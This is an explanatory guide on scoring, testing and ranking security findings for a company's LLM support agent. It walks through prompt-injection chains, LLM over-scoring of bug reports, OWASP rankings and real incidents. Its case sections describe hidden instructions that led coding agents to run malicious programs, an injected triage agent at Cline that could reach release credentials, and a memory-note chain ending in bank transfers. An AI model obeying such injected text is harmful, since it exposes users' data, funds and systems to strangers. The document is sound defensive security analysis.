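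Testers can get estimates of this kind by starting each test from the state the previous link leaves. For link 3 of finding D, this means giving the finance agent a note the support agent wrote during a successful test of link 1. A note the testers wrote themselves might be clearer, and therefore more persuasive, than anything the support agent would save.

The length of an attack chain is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed. Delay seems to make success less likely. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the odds of success fell about threefold over the first three turns for each extra turn before the agent encountered the hostile text. But *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one multi-step attack succeeded in 84.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 3.5 per cent when the researchers stated the same goal directly.

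### How language models score a reported flaw

A team with many findings may ask a language model to score them, but models also tend to infer too much from a story. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug-bounty platform that rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws. Feng and colleagues treated the CVSS ratings that the vendor and the researcher had agreed on for each flaw as the correct answers. The models worked from the original reports, which include the researcher's own account of what an attacker could do. Rewards usually grow with severity, so researchers have a reason to make that account alarming.

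Without additional training, the best set-up chose the right severity level for 49.58 per cent of the reports. Answering "medium" every time would have scored 39.17 per cent. Feng and colleagues tried each model with and without a worked example, and most of them with and without instructions to reason step by step. These variations made little difference for the larger models. Additional training on other reports raised one small model to 56.25 per cent, but the team chose its training settings using results on the same 240 reports, so the figure is probably too high.

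Every set-up without additional training scored at least 45 per cent of the reports too high. This alone would not prove a bias, because a fair scorer with random errors would also be too high about half the time. The stronger evidence is that the worst set-up overestimated 91 per cent of the reports, whereas none underestimated more than 47.9 per cent. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports, and seven of the eight rated more reports as high-severity than actually were.

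Feng and colleagues suggest that one plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high score, while a low score requires showing that no worse route exists, which reports rarely do. People who score an agent's findings face the same asymmetry. A reviewer can describe in a paragraph how finding D could empty a bank account, but would have to examine both agents to show that it could not.

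None of the eight models was among the most capable when the study appeared in October 2026, so newer models may be more accurate. Asking a second model to check the first may help less than expected. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of six model families on more than 31,000 CVEs, in which different models tended to make the same errors.

### Three confusions behind the high scores

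Feng and colleagues examined four reports in depth and read the models' stated reasons to find out what was going wrong. They identified three confusions, each of which raises scores.

Models rate possible harm as if the vulnerability report supported it. One flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and the reporter added that someone could use it to plant login keys. The agreed rating recorded no loss of confidentiality because the flaw disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable rating put that loss at high. DeepSeek-R1 treated two further steps as established: that overwriting files would let the attacker run code, and that running code would expose data.

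The models also confuse the size of a harm with whether an attack crosses an authorisation boundary, the line between things that different security authorities control. The version of CVSS in the study has a separate metric for crossing this boundary. FIRST's example is a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise every system file on a computer. The damage is severe, but according to FIRST the attack crosses no boundary, because the same authority controls Word and those files. All eight models classified the attack as crossing one. An attack on agents can also cross a boundary while doing almost no harm, as it would if the support agent's note reached the finance team's agent and changed only the greeting in a report.

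The third confusion is treating missing information as the worst case. Models often noted that a report was incomplete and then raised the severity. This is less clearly a mistake than the others. Feng and colleagues argue that assessors should score only what the evidence supports, but they also mention that FIRST's user guide tells analysts to assume a "reasonable worst case" for a library when they don't know how programs will use it. A company may sensibly choose to be cautious in the same way, but this becomes a problem when the score doesn't show that choice, as with the default in AIVSS.

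The four reports illustrate these confusions but do not show how common each one is. Feng and colleagues did not count how often each occurred across the 240 reports. The general tendency to overestimate could also have other causes.

### A report in seven fields

Feng and colleagues then designed a report structure with seven fields that separates what a test has shown from what the reporter fears could happen. One of the fields has two parts.

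| Field | What it contains | Confusion it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The affected component, whose authority it runs under and what it controls | Size of harm and crossing a boundary |
| 2 | Where the attack enters and who controls the input | Missing information and the worst case |
| 3 | Conditions the attack needs, such as a setting, a login or an action by the victim | Missing information and the worst case |
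| 4a | The capability the attacker gains | Possible and supported harm |
| 4b | The effect that the test produced | Possible and supported harm |
| 5 | The consequences the reporter claims, quoted but not scored | Possible and supported harm |
| 6 | The facts that the report leaves open, for each CVSS metric | Missing information and the worst case |
| 7 | A summary of the evidence, without exploit code | None, but it limits what a leak would reveal |

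The structured format was tried on four reports. One described an application that let people change an account's email address without entering the password. Claude Opus 5.5 read the original report, reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, and gave a score of 6.1, although the reporter had never claimed a takeover. When the same model read the structured version, it still mentioned a takeover but gave a score of 4.2.

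Small changes in the form's wording had a large effect. When an earlier version stated outright that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, the score fell to 2.4. Part of the improvement may therefore come from how someone fills in field 5, which a language model did for all four reports in the trial. Real reporters might fill it in differently, and those whose reward depends on severity could exaggerate the capability in field 4a.

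The correct score is also unclear. Huntr's published score for the email flaw is 8.1, which counts the takeover, and NVD's is 3.5. The drop from 6.1 to 4.2 brings the model closer to NVD and further from Huntr. Huntr and NVD disagreed on three of the four reports, and NVD's score was higher in one of those three. Some of the models' errors in the larger experiment may also be defensible disagreements with a rating that two parties negotiated. Nobody has measured how often independent experts would agree on such reports, so the highest accuracy a model could reach is unknown.

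The structured reports made uncertainty easier to see, though someone still has to find the missing facts. Claude Haiku 5.5, the less capable of the two models in the trial, marked 10 metrics as undetermined when it read the original reports and 26 with the structured ones. The trial covered only four reports, and only one of the models had extra tools, so it is better evidence that such a form is worth testing than that it works.

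### Chains cut too early

A reviewer who distrusts speculation can also score a flaw too low. In the same trial, Haiku gave only 4.0 to the flaw that let an attacker overwrite files. The reporter's test had only created a file, and the form described control over files conditionally, so the model scored the creation of one file. But people who test flaws usually choose a harmless effect on purpose, to avoid damaging the system.

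Both models avoided this error with two other reports, where the tests showed that an attacker could run commands. One test caused a ten-second delay and the other created an empty file. The models rated both flaws by what running commands allows, rather than by these small effects. Feng and colleagues conclude that an assessor should score the capability an attacker gains by exploiting the flaw. They add that CVSS does not define this capability, so people will sometimes disagree about where it ends.

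For finding B, the attacker capability is reading other customers' orders. Calling the finding harmless because the test disclosed only an invented customer's order would stop the attack chain short of that capability. Someone could also use the names and addresses for identity theft, but scoring the finding for that would extend the chain to steps that the test did not cover.

### Which links demonstrated attacks have shown

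In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute published a proof of concept against two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, they hid instructions in the files of a software library and had the agents check it for security flaws. The agents were in a mode that lets them run commands without asking if they judge the commands safe, and they ran a malicious program from the library.

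Khlaaf and Milanov demonstrated the steps from the hidden text to the running program on four versions of Claude Code and one of Codex. They assumed the earlier step, in which an attacker gets the files into a library that someone will want to check. They inferred that the attack would probably work on other companies' coding agents.

In this attack, the same misleading text defeated both the agent's resistance to hidden instructions and its judgement about safe commands by describing the program as a routine part of the project's security checks. A reviewer who measured each defence alone and multiplied the failure rates, as if the defences were independent, could have badly underestimated the risk.

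An attack on Cline, another AI coding tool, reached real users, but its middle steps are less certain. In December 2025, Cline's developers added an agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on the project's GitHub page. Khan's *Clinejection* explains that a prompt injection in a report could make the agent run an attacker's code. That code could tamper with a cache of files that the release process reused, and then steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Khan disclosed the flaw on 9 February 2026. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that eight days later, someone published an unauthorised version that installed a different agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of developers who updated.

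The last links are well established. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours, and the AI Incident Database records that its publisher used a valid access token. Khan had described the earlier links and had a proof of concept on a test repository. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* states that the attacker found this proof of concept and used it against Cline, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* gives a similar account. However, SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token. The link between the prompt injection and the stolen token is therefore still an inference, although the timing makes Khan's route very plausible.

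Cline also shows how easily a reviewer could stop too soon. Willison (2026) notes that the process running the sorting agent had no access to the publishing credentials, which seemed to limit what an injection could do. But that process shared a cache with the release process, and an attacker who controlled the agent could write to it. This write access was part of the attacker's capability from the start, even though it didn't appear in the agent's list of secrets. To assess what an attacker gains, reviewers should look at everything the agent can change as well as everything it can read.

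An attack can be a chain of steps even if the victim sees a single event. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, analyses a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let one crafted email extract a company's data without anyone clicking. The attack had to get past defences including Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its removal of links. It is similar to finding A, which is another good reason to test that finding.

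### How to score and test a chain

Reviewers should score the attacker capability they have shown and list the later links separately. Of the links whose failure would break the chain, they should next test the one that is easiest to test. For finding B, they should score the ability to read other customers' orders. Finding D has no score yet because nobody has shown any capability. The bank transfers stay on the list as a possible consequence, alongside the five untested links.

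If a later link depends on a setting, reviewers can give a score for each case. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant, that let other browser extensions make it read a user's email. Manifold Security, the company that found the flaw, rated it high by default and critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking. Readers can check their own setting to see which rating applies.

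The next table applies the testing part of the rule to finding D. The times are rough guesses for the fictional company.

| Link | Cheapest check | Time | Could the result break the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The support agent saves the instruction | Send hostile emails to the test copy | 1 day | Not for certain, since failed runs only limit the success rate |
| 2. The finance agent reads the note | Read its permissions | 1 hour | Yes, if it has no access |
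| 3. It treats the note as an instruction | Build and test a copy of the finance agent | 2 weeks | Not for certain |
| 4. It orders a transfer to the attacker | Read the payment tool's settings | 1 hour | Yes, if it can pay only approved accounts |
| 5. Nobody stops the transfer | Ask the finance team how it approves payments | 1 hour | Perhaps, but people sometimes approve things without reading them |

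Links that depend on settings or code are best checked first, because the checks are quick and conclusive. Where the choice is less obvious, reviewers can divide the time each check takes by the chance that the link will fail, and start with the smallest result. If the links are independent and every check is conclusive, this order minimises the expected time until one fails or all have passed. If links 2 and 3 each have a 50 per cent chance of failure, link 2 scores 2 hours and link 3 scores 160, counting two weeks as 80 hours. The guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the order.

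A possible theft of company funds can reasonably go without a score while its probability is a guess. If the attacker could take 2 million euros, a 3 per cent chance would mean an expected loss of 60,000 euros, which may well exceed the cost of finding B, but the 3 per cent comes from five guesses. The reviewers can replace two of those guesses in two hours, and the large possible loss is a strong reason to do so soon. Until someone has checked whether the finance agent can read the notes, that loss is only a weak reason to start a month of work on the agent.

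If the finance agent has no access to the notes, finding D is wrong about the current system. The company could still lose money another way, such as through an instruction hidden in an invoice that the finance agent reads directly. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios draw attention to one detailed sequence and away from outcomes that can happen in many ways. The reviewers should therefore close this chain but keep asking how else a stranger's text could reach the finance agent. If the payment tool can pay only approved accounts, that limit would block both attacks, whereas the missing access to the notes blocks only the first.

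## What the public record of incidents can show

While a finding is still untested, reviewers can look up how often attackers have used the same kind of weakness elsewhere. Findings A, B and D all depend on prompt injection, and the public record contains few prompt injection attacks. Probably only a small share of such attacks become public, so the low count is a poor reason to postpone work on all three findings.

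### How OWASP combined a vote with incidents

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models used to rest entirely on practitioners' judgement. The *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, published in August, is the first edition to combine a vote with incident data. ReversingLabs, a security vendor that interviewed the project's co-chair Steve Wilson, reports that the team gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for classifier programs to sort them into categories. The vote makes up 75 per cent of the ranking and the incidents 25 per cent.

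| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | How the vote and the incidents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | High on both |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Practitioners now worry more about it |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

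Excessive agency means a model has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires, as in finding C. Unbounded consumption means someone can run up huge computing costs. Misinformation covers false output that a person or another program acts on.

Prompt injection could account for hundreds of incidents even though it is outside the top ten categories. If each incident belongs to only one category, at least ten categories have as many incidents as prompt injection, so prompt injection could account for up to 603 of the 6,639. There are more incidents with too little detail to sort (1,075) than that maximum, and nobody knows how many of them involved injected text.

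The stated weights do not fully explain the ranking. Suppose OWASP had averaged the ranks from the two sources. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents, so its weighted rank would be at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

If sensitive information disclosure ranked second on both, its weighted rank would be 2.0, enough for first place. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, such as vote margins, or made a separate adjustment for prompt injection.

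### Arguments about the weighting

Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project's leads gave the practitioner vote more weight because they did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn the judgement of people who do the work. A single popular product or an energetic group of researchers can dominate a year's reports. Practitioners also know about attacks they blocked and incidents their employers kept quiet, which appear in no public database. When they vote, they can also consider systems that companies are only now starting to use.

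The practitioners who vote on the ranking also see news coverage of incidents, and some of them sell protection against the risks they rank. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, says in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement matches the incidents most clearly on excessive agency. That match would be stronger confirmation if the voters had never heard of the incidents.

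It is also unclear what the combined ranking measures. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what worries practitioners, while the incident data reflect what has caused harm. A weighted sum of the two is neither the probability of an attack nor the expected loss from one. The ranking can also change a lot with the weights. With equal weights, prompt injection's average rank in the example above would go from 3.5 to 6.0. If misinformation were ninth in the vote and third on incidents, its average would go from 7.5 to 6.0, and the two would tie.

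OWASP could test its weights by checking which ones best predict the following year's incidents, much as Empirical Security tests its forecasts of exploitation. But that test would favor weights that best predict reported incidents, and some incidents go unreported. A cautious mixture of the vote and the incidents is defensible for a list meant to guide a whole industry. Reviewers who want a starting estimate for one class of finding will learn more by looking at the two separately, because a disagreement between them is a reason to find out what is missing from each.

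### Whether good defences explain the low count

OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard against prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the security vendor Invicti, calls this the main reason prompt injection stayed first on the list.

OWASP takes the small number of recorded prompt injection attacks as a sign that defenders are holding a dangerous attack back. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a large number would also have shown that prompt injection is dangerous. To tell whether the small number reflects strong defences or a lack of attackers, someone would need to count blocked attempts, or compare companies that have good defences with similar companies that do not.

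Some practitioners' views also fit poorly with the explanation that strong defences keep the incident count low. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them. If so, controls outside the model would have to be the main reason for the low count. Invicti says that instructions hidden in images, audio or video are an increasingly practical attack that few companies defend against. Strong defences could not explain a lack of incidents involving that attack.

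Attackers may have easier options, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. That would be a reason to lower the estimate for prompt injection, but perhaps only temporarily, because attackers can change methods faster than a company can redesign its agent.

Even if OWASP is right, the support agent's owners have little reason to be reassured by the low count. It would reflect the experience of companies that have invested in defences, whereas the support agent can send mail to any address and has no refund limit in code.

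### What the databases count as an incident

Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws that someone found and reported, whether or not an attacker exploited them. OWASP's 6,639 incidents therefore probably include many flaws that only researchers have exploited. Any count meant to show what attackers do should separate out research demonstrations, as the Agent Incident Registry does.

These databases also suit some weaknesses better than others. A CVE works well for a flaw that a vendor can patch in a particular version. If an agent follows instructions in a hostile email because models in general can be misled, there may be no faulty line of code and no version that fixes the problem. Such a weakness is less likely to get an entry, so the databases would undercount prompt injection.

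The description of an incident can also leave out its cause. Suppose an attacker used the weakness in finding B against the live support agent. A customer would complain that a stranger had seen their order, and the company might announce that its email system had disclosed personal data. A classifier given the announcement would label the incident sensitive information disclosure, because the text describes the harm but not the hostile instruction. If the order lookup returned more than the agent needed, the incident would also count as excessive agency. One attack can belong to all three categories, and prompt injection is the easiest to miss because only the agent's logs would show it.

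This could partly explain why disclosure and excessive agency rank high on incidents in OWASP's figures while prompt injection ranks low. The first two categories describe results that outsiders can see, but outsiders usually can't see whether prompt injection was the cause. Nobody has measured how much of the gap comes from classification. OWASP could find out by having analysts trace the cause in a random sample of the disclosure incidents.

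The high count for misinformation is weak evidence about attacks for a different reason. A model can give a wrong answer without any attacker, and anyone who receives the answer can report it. These incidents are little help in judging whether a hostile email would work on the support agent, but they strengthen the case for repeating the test in finding B without the hostile instruction.

### What advisories about agents add

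OWASP covers the risks of models that have tools, keep memory between sessions and trigger events in a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. The support agent fits that description, so incidents from simpler applications are an imperfect guide to its risks.

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, version 2.01, deals with agents directly. The 2025 edition described plausible threats, while Help Net Security reports that the new one catalogues CVEs, vendor advisories and breach reports. The article's headline says that prompt injection still drives most security failures of agents in production. Prompt injection ranks low on incidents in the Top 10, but the two reports cover different systems, and people who investigate an agent's failure may identify a cause that a classifier would miss. This contrast is a good reason not to apply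 the Top 10's low count to agents.

One of the incidents involved LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models and is a component of dozens of agent frameworks. A version with a backdoor was available for three hours in March 2026 and had nearly 47,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably smaller, because automated build systems can download the same package many times a day. Still, the event could have affected thousands of systems, and an incident database might count it only once. Incident counts are therefore a poor measure of the harm a class of weakness has done.

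Advisory counts are even easier to misread. OpenClaw has more than 255 security advisories, a number equal to almost 4 per cent of the incidents OWASP classified. This high count may partly reflect how many people have looked for flaws in such a popular open-source agent.

An agent with fewer advisories can be less secure than one with more. Suppose two agents each start with 100 flaws. Researchers find 60 in the popular agent and 2 in the obscure one, and the developers fix all of them. The popular agent now has 60 advisories and 40 remaining flaws, while the obscure one has 2 advisories and 98 remaining flaws.

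Counts also depend on how a project reports its flaws. One developer may publish an advisory for each flaw, while another may fix ten in a routine update without mentioning them. If two products have had similar scrutiny and report flaws in the same way, a much higher count for one is some evidence that its developers made more mistakes. Reviewers can rarely confirm those conditions. They do not hold when comparing the support agent with any public product, because no outsider has ever examined the agent.

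The content of advisories is often more useful than their number. If advisories show that text from a web page could alter an agent's stored memory in several products, reviewers of another agent with memory should check for the same path. Finding D deserves that check even if there are only a few such advisories.

### Attempts, tools for sale and confirmed harm

Reports that attackers "use" prompt injection can rest on very different kinds of evidence. Hostile instructions on a web page or in an email show that someone tried an attack, or perhaps a test or a prank, but not that an agent obeyed. An advertisement for an attack tool shows that a seller expects buyers, but sellers exaggerate, and the tool may work only against older models. To confirm harm, investigators need to show that an agent read the text, acted on it and caused the damage.

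Several well-known cases fall short of that last standard or concern a different kind of attack.

| Case | What happened | Evidence about prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Cline, a coding agent | Someone published an unauthorised version that reached real users | Strong but incomplete, since nobody has confirmed how the attacker stole the token |
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Researchers found a flaw that let one email extract data | A working demonstration, not an attack |
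| LiteLLM, a package used in agents | A version with a backdoor reached the public | None, because the malicious code was in the package itself |
| Langflow, a tool for building agents | Attackers exploited a missing login check | None, because the attack did not need to mislead a model |

In May 2025, CISA added a flaw in Langflow, which is agent software, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw let anyone who could reach a vulnerable server run code on it without a password. The entry is a good reason to check whether an agent's own servers are exposed to the internet, a common problem in ordinary software too. But it doesn't justify raising the estimate for findings A or B, which a reviewer who only counted agent products in the catalogue would miss.

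Lists of AI incidents can also include attacks in which the attacker used AI as a tool. Claw Times, a minor news site, reports that OWASP's round-up for January to early April 2026 contained eight incidents. One was a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Anthropic's Claude to gather information and develop exploits. The breach suggests that attackers can work faster with AI, but it does not show that they can take control of someone else's agent.

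The company's own mail is a better place to look for attempts against the support agent. Reviewers could search a year of customer messages for text addressed to an AI system and compare any matches with the agent's logs. Even a failed attempt would show them that someone has thought of attacking this agent, which they could not learn from a public list. If they found nothing, an attacker could still have used wording they did not search for.

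### Why many attacks never become public

A successful attack reaches the public record only if the company notices it, traces the cause and lets someone publish it. Suppose companies notice half of the attacks, trace 20 per cent of those to injected text, and disclose 20 per cent of the ones they trace. Only 2 per cent of attacks would then appear in public as prompt injection:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02

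These shares are guesses, but they show how a few ordinary obstacles can keep nearly all incidents out of the public record. Companies also have more trouble hiding a payment system that stops working than a few customer records sent to a stranger, so quiet theft probably makes up a smaller share of recorded incidents than of actual ones.

New laws may improve reporting, though perhaps not for agents like this one. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to tell the authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product they sell. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, notes that this duty is not aimed at such agents. It would probably not apply to a company that builds an agent for its own use, because the company does not sell it. Reports to an authority also do not automatically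 become public.

The record is also short. Wilson says that 2026 was the first year with enough incident data to influence the list, and that the risks were purely theoretical when the project began three years earlier. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, another of ReversingLabs' interviewees, says that most applications in 2024 were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools. Agents with memory and broad permissions became normal only later, so few have been running long enough for an attack to happen, be discovered and be recorded in a database.

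Growth in the number of agents makes incident trends hard to interpret. If the number of agents triples in a year and the number of incidents doubles, each agent has become less likely to suffer one. OWASP's figures count incidents but not how many applications were running or how much work they did, so they can't show the risk to an average agent.

### How far to move a starting estimate

The reporting rate determines how reassuring a lack of reported incidents should be. Suppose a reviewer thinks attackers are equally likely to succeed against a class of agent 10 or 100 times a year, and finds no public reports from the past year. Assume also that each successful attack has the same, independent chance of becoming public.

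| Share of attacks that become public | Chance of no reports if there are 100 attacks | Chance of no reports if there are 10 attacks | Revised probability of the higher number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.2% | 82% | 98% | 46% |

If 2 per cent of incidents are reported, the lack of reports is strong evidence for the lower number, and the probability of the higher one falls from 50 to 14 per cent. If only 0.2 per cent are reported, that probability barely changes. Nobody knows the reporting rate for in-house agents, but the obstacles to disclosure make a very low one plausible. Reviewers should therefore lower their estimate only slightly when they find no public reports. They can lower it further for harms that would be hard to hide, such as an agent publicly insulting customers.

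Confirmed attacks can justify a larger change in the other direction, because a single well-documented case shows that attackers are willing and able to use the weakness. The increase should depend on how similar the attacked system was to the one under review. An attack on another company's email agent that had access to private records and no limit on recipients would be a good reason to raise the estimate for finding A considerably. The Cline attack is a weaker reason, because its agent could run commands and shared files with a release process, and the support agent can do neither.

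As a rough rule, a team that rates classes of finding as unlikely, possible or likely to be attacked could raise a class by one level based on public incidents. A lack of public incidents should lower a class only when incidents of that kind usually become public. This resembles OWASP's quarter-weight, which can shift an entry by a tier but cannot reorder the whole list. The rule is a judgement, and nobody has tested whether it improves decisions.

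The estimate for a class cannot show whether a particular finding is true. Even if investigators had confirmed 1,000 attacks on other email agents, finding A would be wrong if the support agent's mail tool had an address check that the reviewers overlooked. The test email in finding B worked on the test copy, and that would be true even if investigators had confirmed no attacks. Both findings should therefore keep their evidence grades, however many attacks are confirmed elsewhere.

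## Ranking findings before exploitation is proven

The support agent's reviewers have six findings but a working attack for only one, finding B. They could fix only findings that someone has shown to be exploitable, and so start with B alone. Or they could assume that an attacker will eventually control the model and limit what the agent can do without waiting for proof, which would mean starting on A, C and F as well. Government agencies and experienced security teams have made good arguments for both policies.

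### Fix only what someone has demonstrated

GitHub, a code-hosting site, pays outside researchers who report flaws in it. The stricter rules in GitHub's *Raising the bar* require each report to include a working proof of concept that shows what an attacker could achieve. If a researcher writes "this could lead to…" without showing that it does, the report is incomplete.

The main argument for this policy is that reviewers have limited time. GitHub receives far more reports than it used to, partly because AI tools make them easier to produce, and some companies have closed their reward programmes. Shubham Shah, a co-founder of the security company Assetnote, says in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. A speculative finding therefore takes up a reviewer's time and delays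 the repair of real flaws. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for people who work on Google's open-source browser, tells them to skip the prose about impact or theory in AI-written reports and look for the actual bug.

The policy also protects users from needless restrictions. Every limit on the support agent makes it less useful to someone, and a team that adds one for every plausible attack could end up with an agent that does very little.

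A proof of concept can still be wrong. Intigriti's *Vulnerability report writing with AI* gives the example of a language model that writes an attack on a firewall and runs it successfully against a test server without ever switching on the firewall's rules. GitHub also makes exceptions to its own policy by fixing some weaknesses that nobody has shown to be dangerous and thanking the researcher with merchandise instead of money.

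GitHub's rules exclude some prompt injection for a different reason. If a user chooses to give an AI tool hostile content, GitHub regards trusting that content as the user's decision. The support agent's owners can't use this argument, because the agent reads every email that arrives and the customer whose order leaks in finding B made no such decision.

### Assume that the model will be compromised

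Since prompt injection may never be fully fixed, David C advises designers to judge its impact as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the support agent, that means asking what a stranger could do with its mailbox, order lookup, database credential and refund function. The answers already justify work on A, C and F, although nobody has made those attacks succeed.

He also cites SQL injection as an example of what happened when companies waited. Attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites but few sites had dealt with the danger. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern. A company that waits for a demonstration may first see one in a real attack.

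The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that methods for evaluating agents are still immature. Results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real deployments. If tests are this unreliable, the lack of a successful attack is a weak reason to do nothing. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

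This policy could rule out the support agent altogether if followed strictly. The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and handling customer records and paying refunds hardly qualify. Most companies that have built such an agent will want to keep it and will need to decide which limits are worth imposing.

Assuming that the model will obey an attacker establishes only the steps that depend on the model. In finding D, the five-step chain that ends in bank transfers, the finance team's agent may have no access to the support agent's notes. An attacker who controlled both models could not change that, so D remains a conjecture under either policy.

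### The price of each mistake

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has backed both kinds of advice. In May 2026, it was a partner in the guidance on agents. In June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. CyberScoop lists the four criteria: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker could fully automate the attack, whether the attack would give them control of the system, and whether there is evidence of real attacks.

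These positions are compatible because the directive and the guidance deal with different problems. Federal agencies run a lot of published software, and treating every flaw as urgent would delay fixes for the dangerous ones. An agent's designer can often block a whole class of attacks with one limit, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

The directive would also be little help with the support agent. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, CISA's guidance does not address flaws that attackers use before CISA adds them to its catalogue, or flaws that have no patch. The catalogue does not cover in-house agents, and no supplier issues patches for them.

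A company can make two mistakes with an unproven finding. It can waste work fixing a weakness that nobody could have exploited, or leave one that somebody does exploit. The two policies differ mainly over which mistake is worse. GitHub receives many reports and requires the researcher to produce the proof, so asking for a demonstration adds very little to its own work. David C is thinking of systems in which a limit is a fairly small burden, a breach does serious damage and a failed test proves little. The support agent's reviewers are responsible for both the tests and the fixes, so they need to weigh the two mistakes against each other for each finding.

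### Seven criteria for ranking

| Criterion | Question | Example from the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the capability shown | What could an attacker do immediately after using the weakness? | B: read other customers' orders |
| Evidence grade | How much has anyone shown about this system? | D: nothing |
| Exposure to untrusted input | Who can get text to the weak point? | A and B: anyone who can send email |
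| Reversibility | Could the company undo the harm? | C: yes, if it has good backups. A: no |
| Cost of fixing | How much work is it, and what do users lose? | A: some customers would have to wait for an employee |
| Cost of testing | What would a useful test require? | D: copies of two agents |
| Findings removed | What else would the same fix solve? | A stricter order lookup fixes B and most of A |

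An agent can be exposed to strangers even if they can't connect to its server over the internet, which is the usual test of exposure for an ordinary server. The support agent could run on an internal server and still read whatever strangers write, because the mail system delivers it.

A team that works through a list of findings one at a time can easily miss how many of them a single fix would remove. If the order lookup returned only orders belonging to the sender of the current email, the attack in finding B would fail however persuasive the email was, and most of the records in finding A would also be out of reach. A read-only credential, the fix for finding C, would also stop the agent from altering orders after any future injection.

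Reviewers should check that a proposed fix would also stop attacks they didn't test. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A filter that recognised the test email in finding B would stop that email but probably few other attacks.

### Why severity and evidence should stay separate

Multiplying the first two criteria, severity and evidence grade, can give the same score to findings that need different responses. Suppose reviewers rate severity from 1 to 10 and grade evidence from 0 to 5. A minor leak with severity 3 and grade 4 scores 12, and so does a serious one with severity 6 and grade 2. The minor leak needs a modest repair, since someone has already shown that it happens, while the serious one needs either a test or a precautionary limit.

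The tie also depends on how the reviewers number the grades, which only put findings in order. If they had numbered the same six grades 1 to 6, the minor leak would get 15 and the serious one 18, breaking the tie even though the findings are the same.

With the original numbering, any finding at grade 0 gets a product of zero, so finding D would rank below a confirmed spelling mistake, even though reading one page of settings might show that the bank transfers are a real danger. AIVSS, OWASP's score for agents, errs in the other direction because evidence hardly changes a high score. OWASP nevertheless recommends the AIVSS ranking as the main guide to what to fix.

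A team can plot findings on a chart with severity on one axis and evidence on the other. Severe, well-supported findings need fixing at once, and minor, poorly supported ones can usually wait. Severe findings with little evidence are harder to decide on, and the right decision depends mostly on how much effort a fix and a test would take.

### Whether to leave, fix or test

The calculation needs four estimates:

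- *p* is the probability that the weakness is real in the live agent.
- *L* is the expected loss over the next year if the weakness is real and the company leaves it. It already allows for the chance that nobody attacks.
- *F* is the cost of fixing it, including any inconvenience to users.
- *T* is the cost of testing whether it is real.

If the company leaves the finding alone, its expected cost is *pL*. If it fixes the weakness without testing, it pays *F*. A perfect test always gives the right answer, so the company pays for the test and then for the fix only if the weakness is real:

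T + pF

Real tests can miss things. If the test fails to detect a real weakness with probability *m*, the company will sometimes pay for the test and suffer the loss anyway. The expected cost is then

T + p(1 − m)F + pmL

Rearranging this shows that a test is better than doing nothing only when

T < p(1 − m)(L − F)

A test is worth more when the weakness is fairly likely, the test is good at detecting it, and a fix would cost much less than the loss. It is worthless if the company would do the same thing whatever the result.

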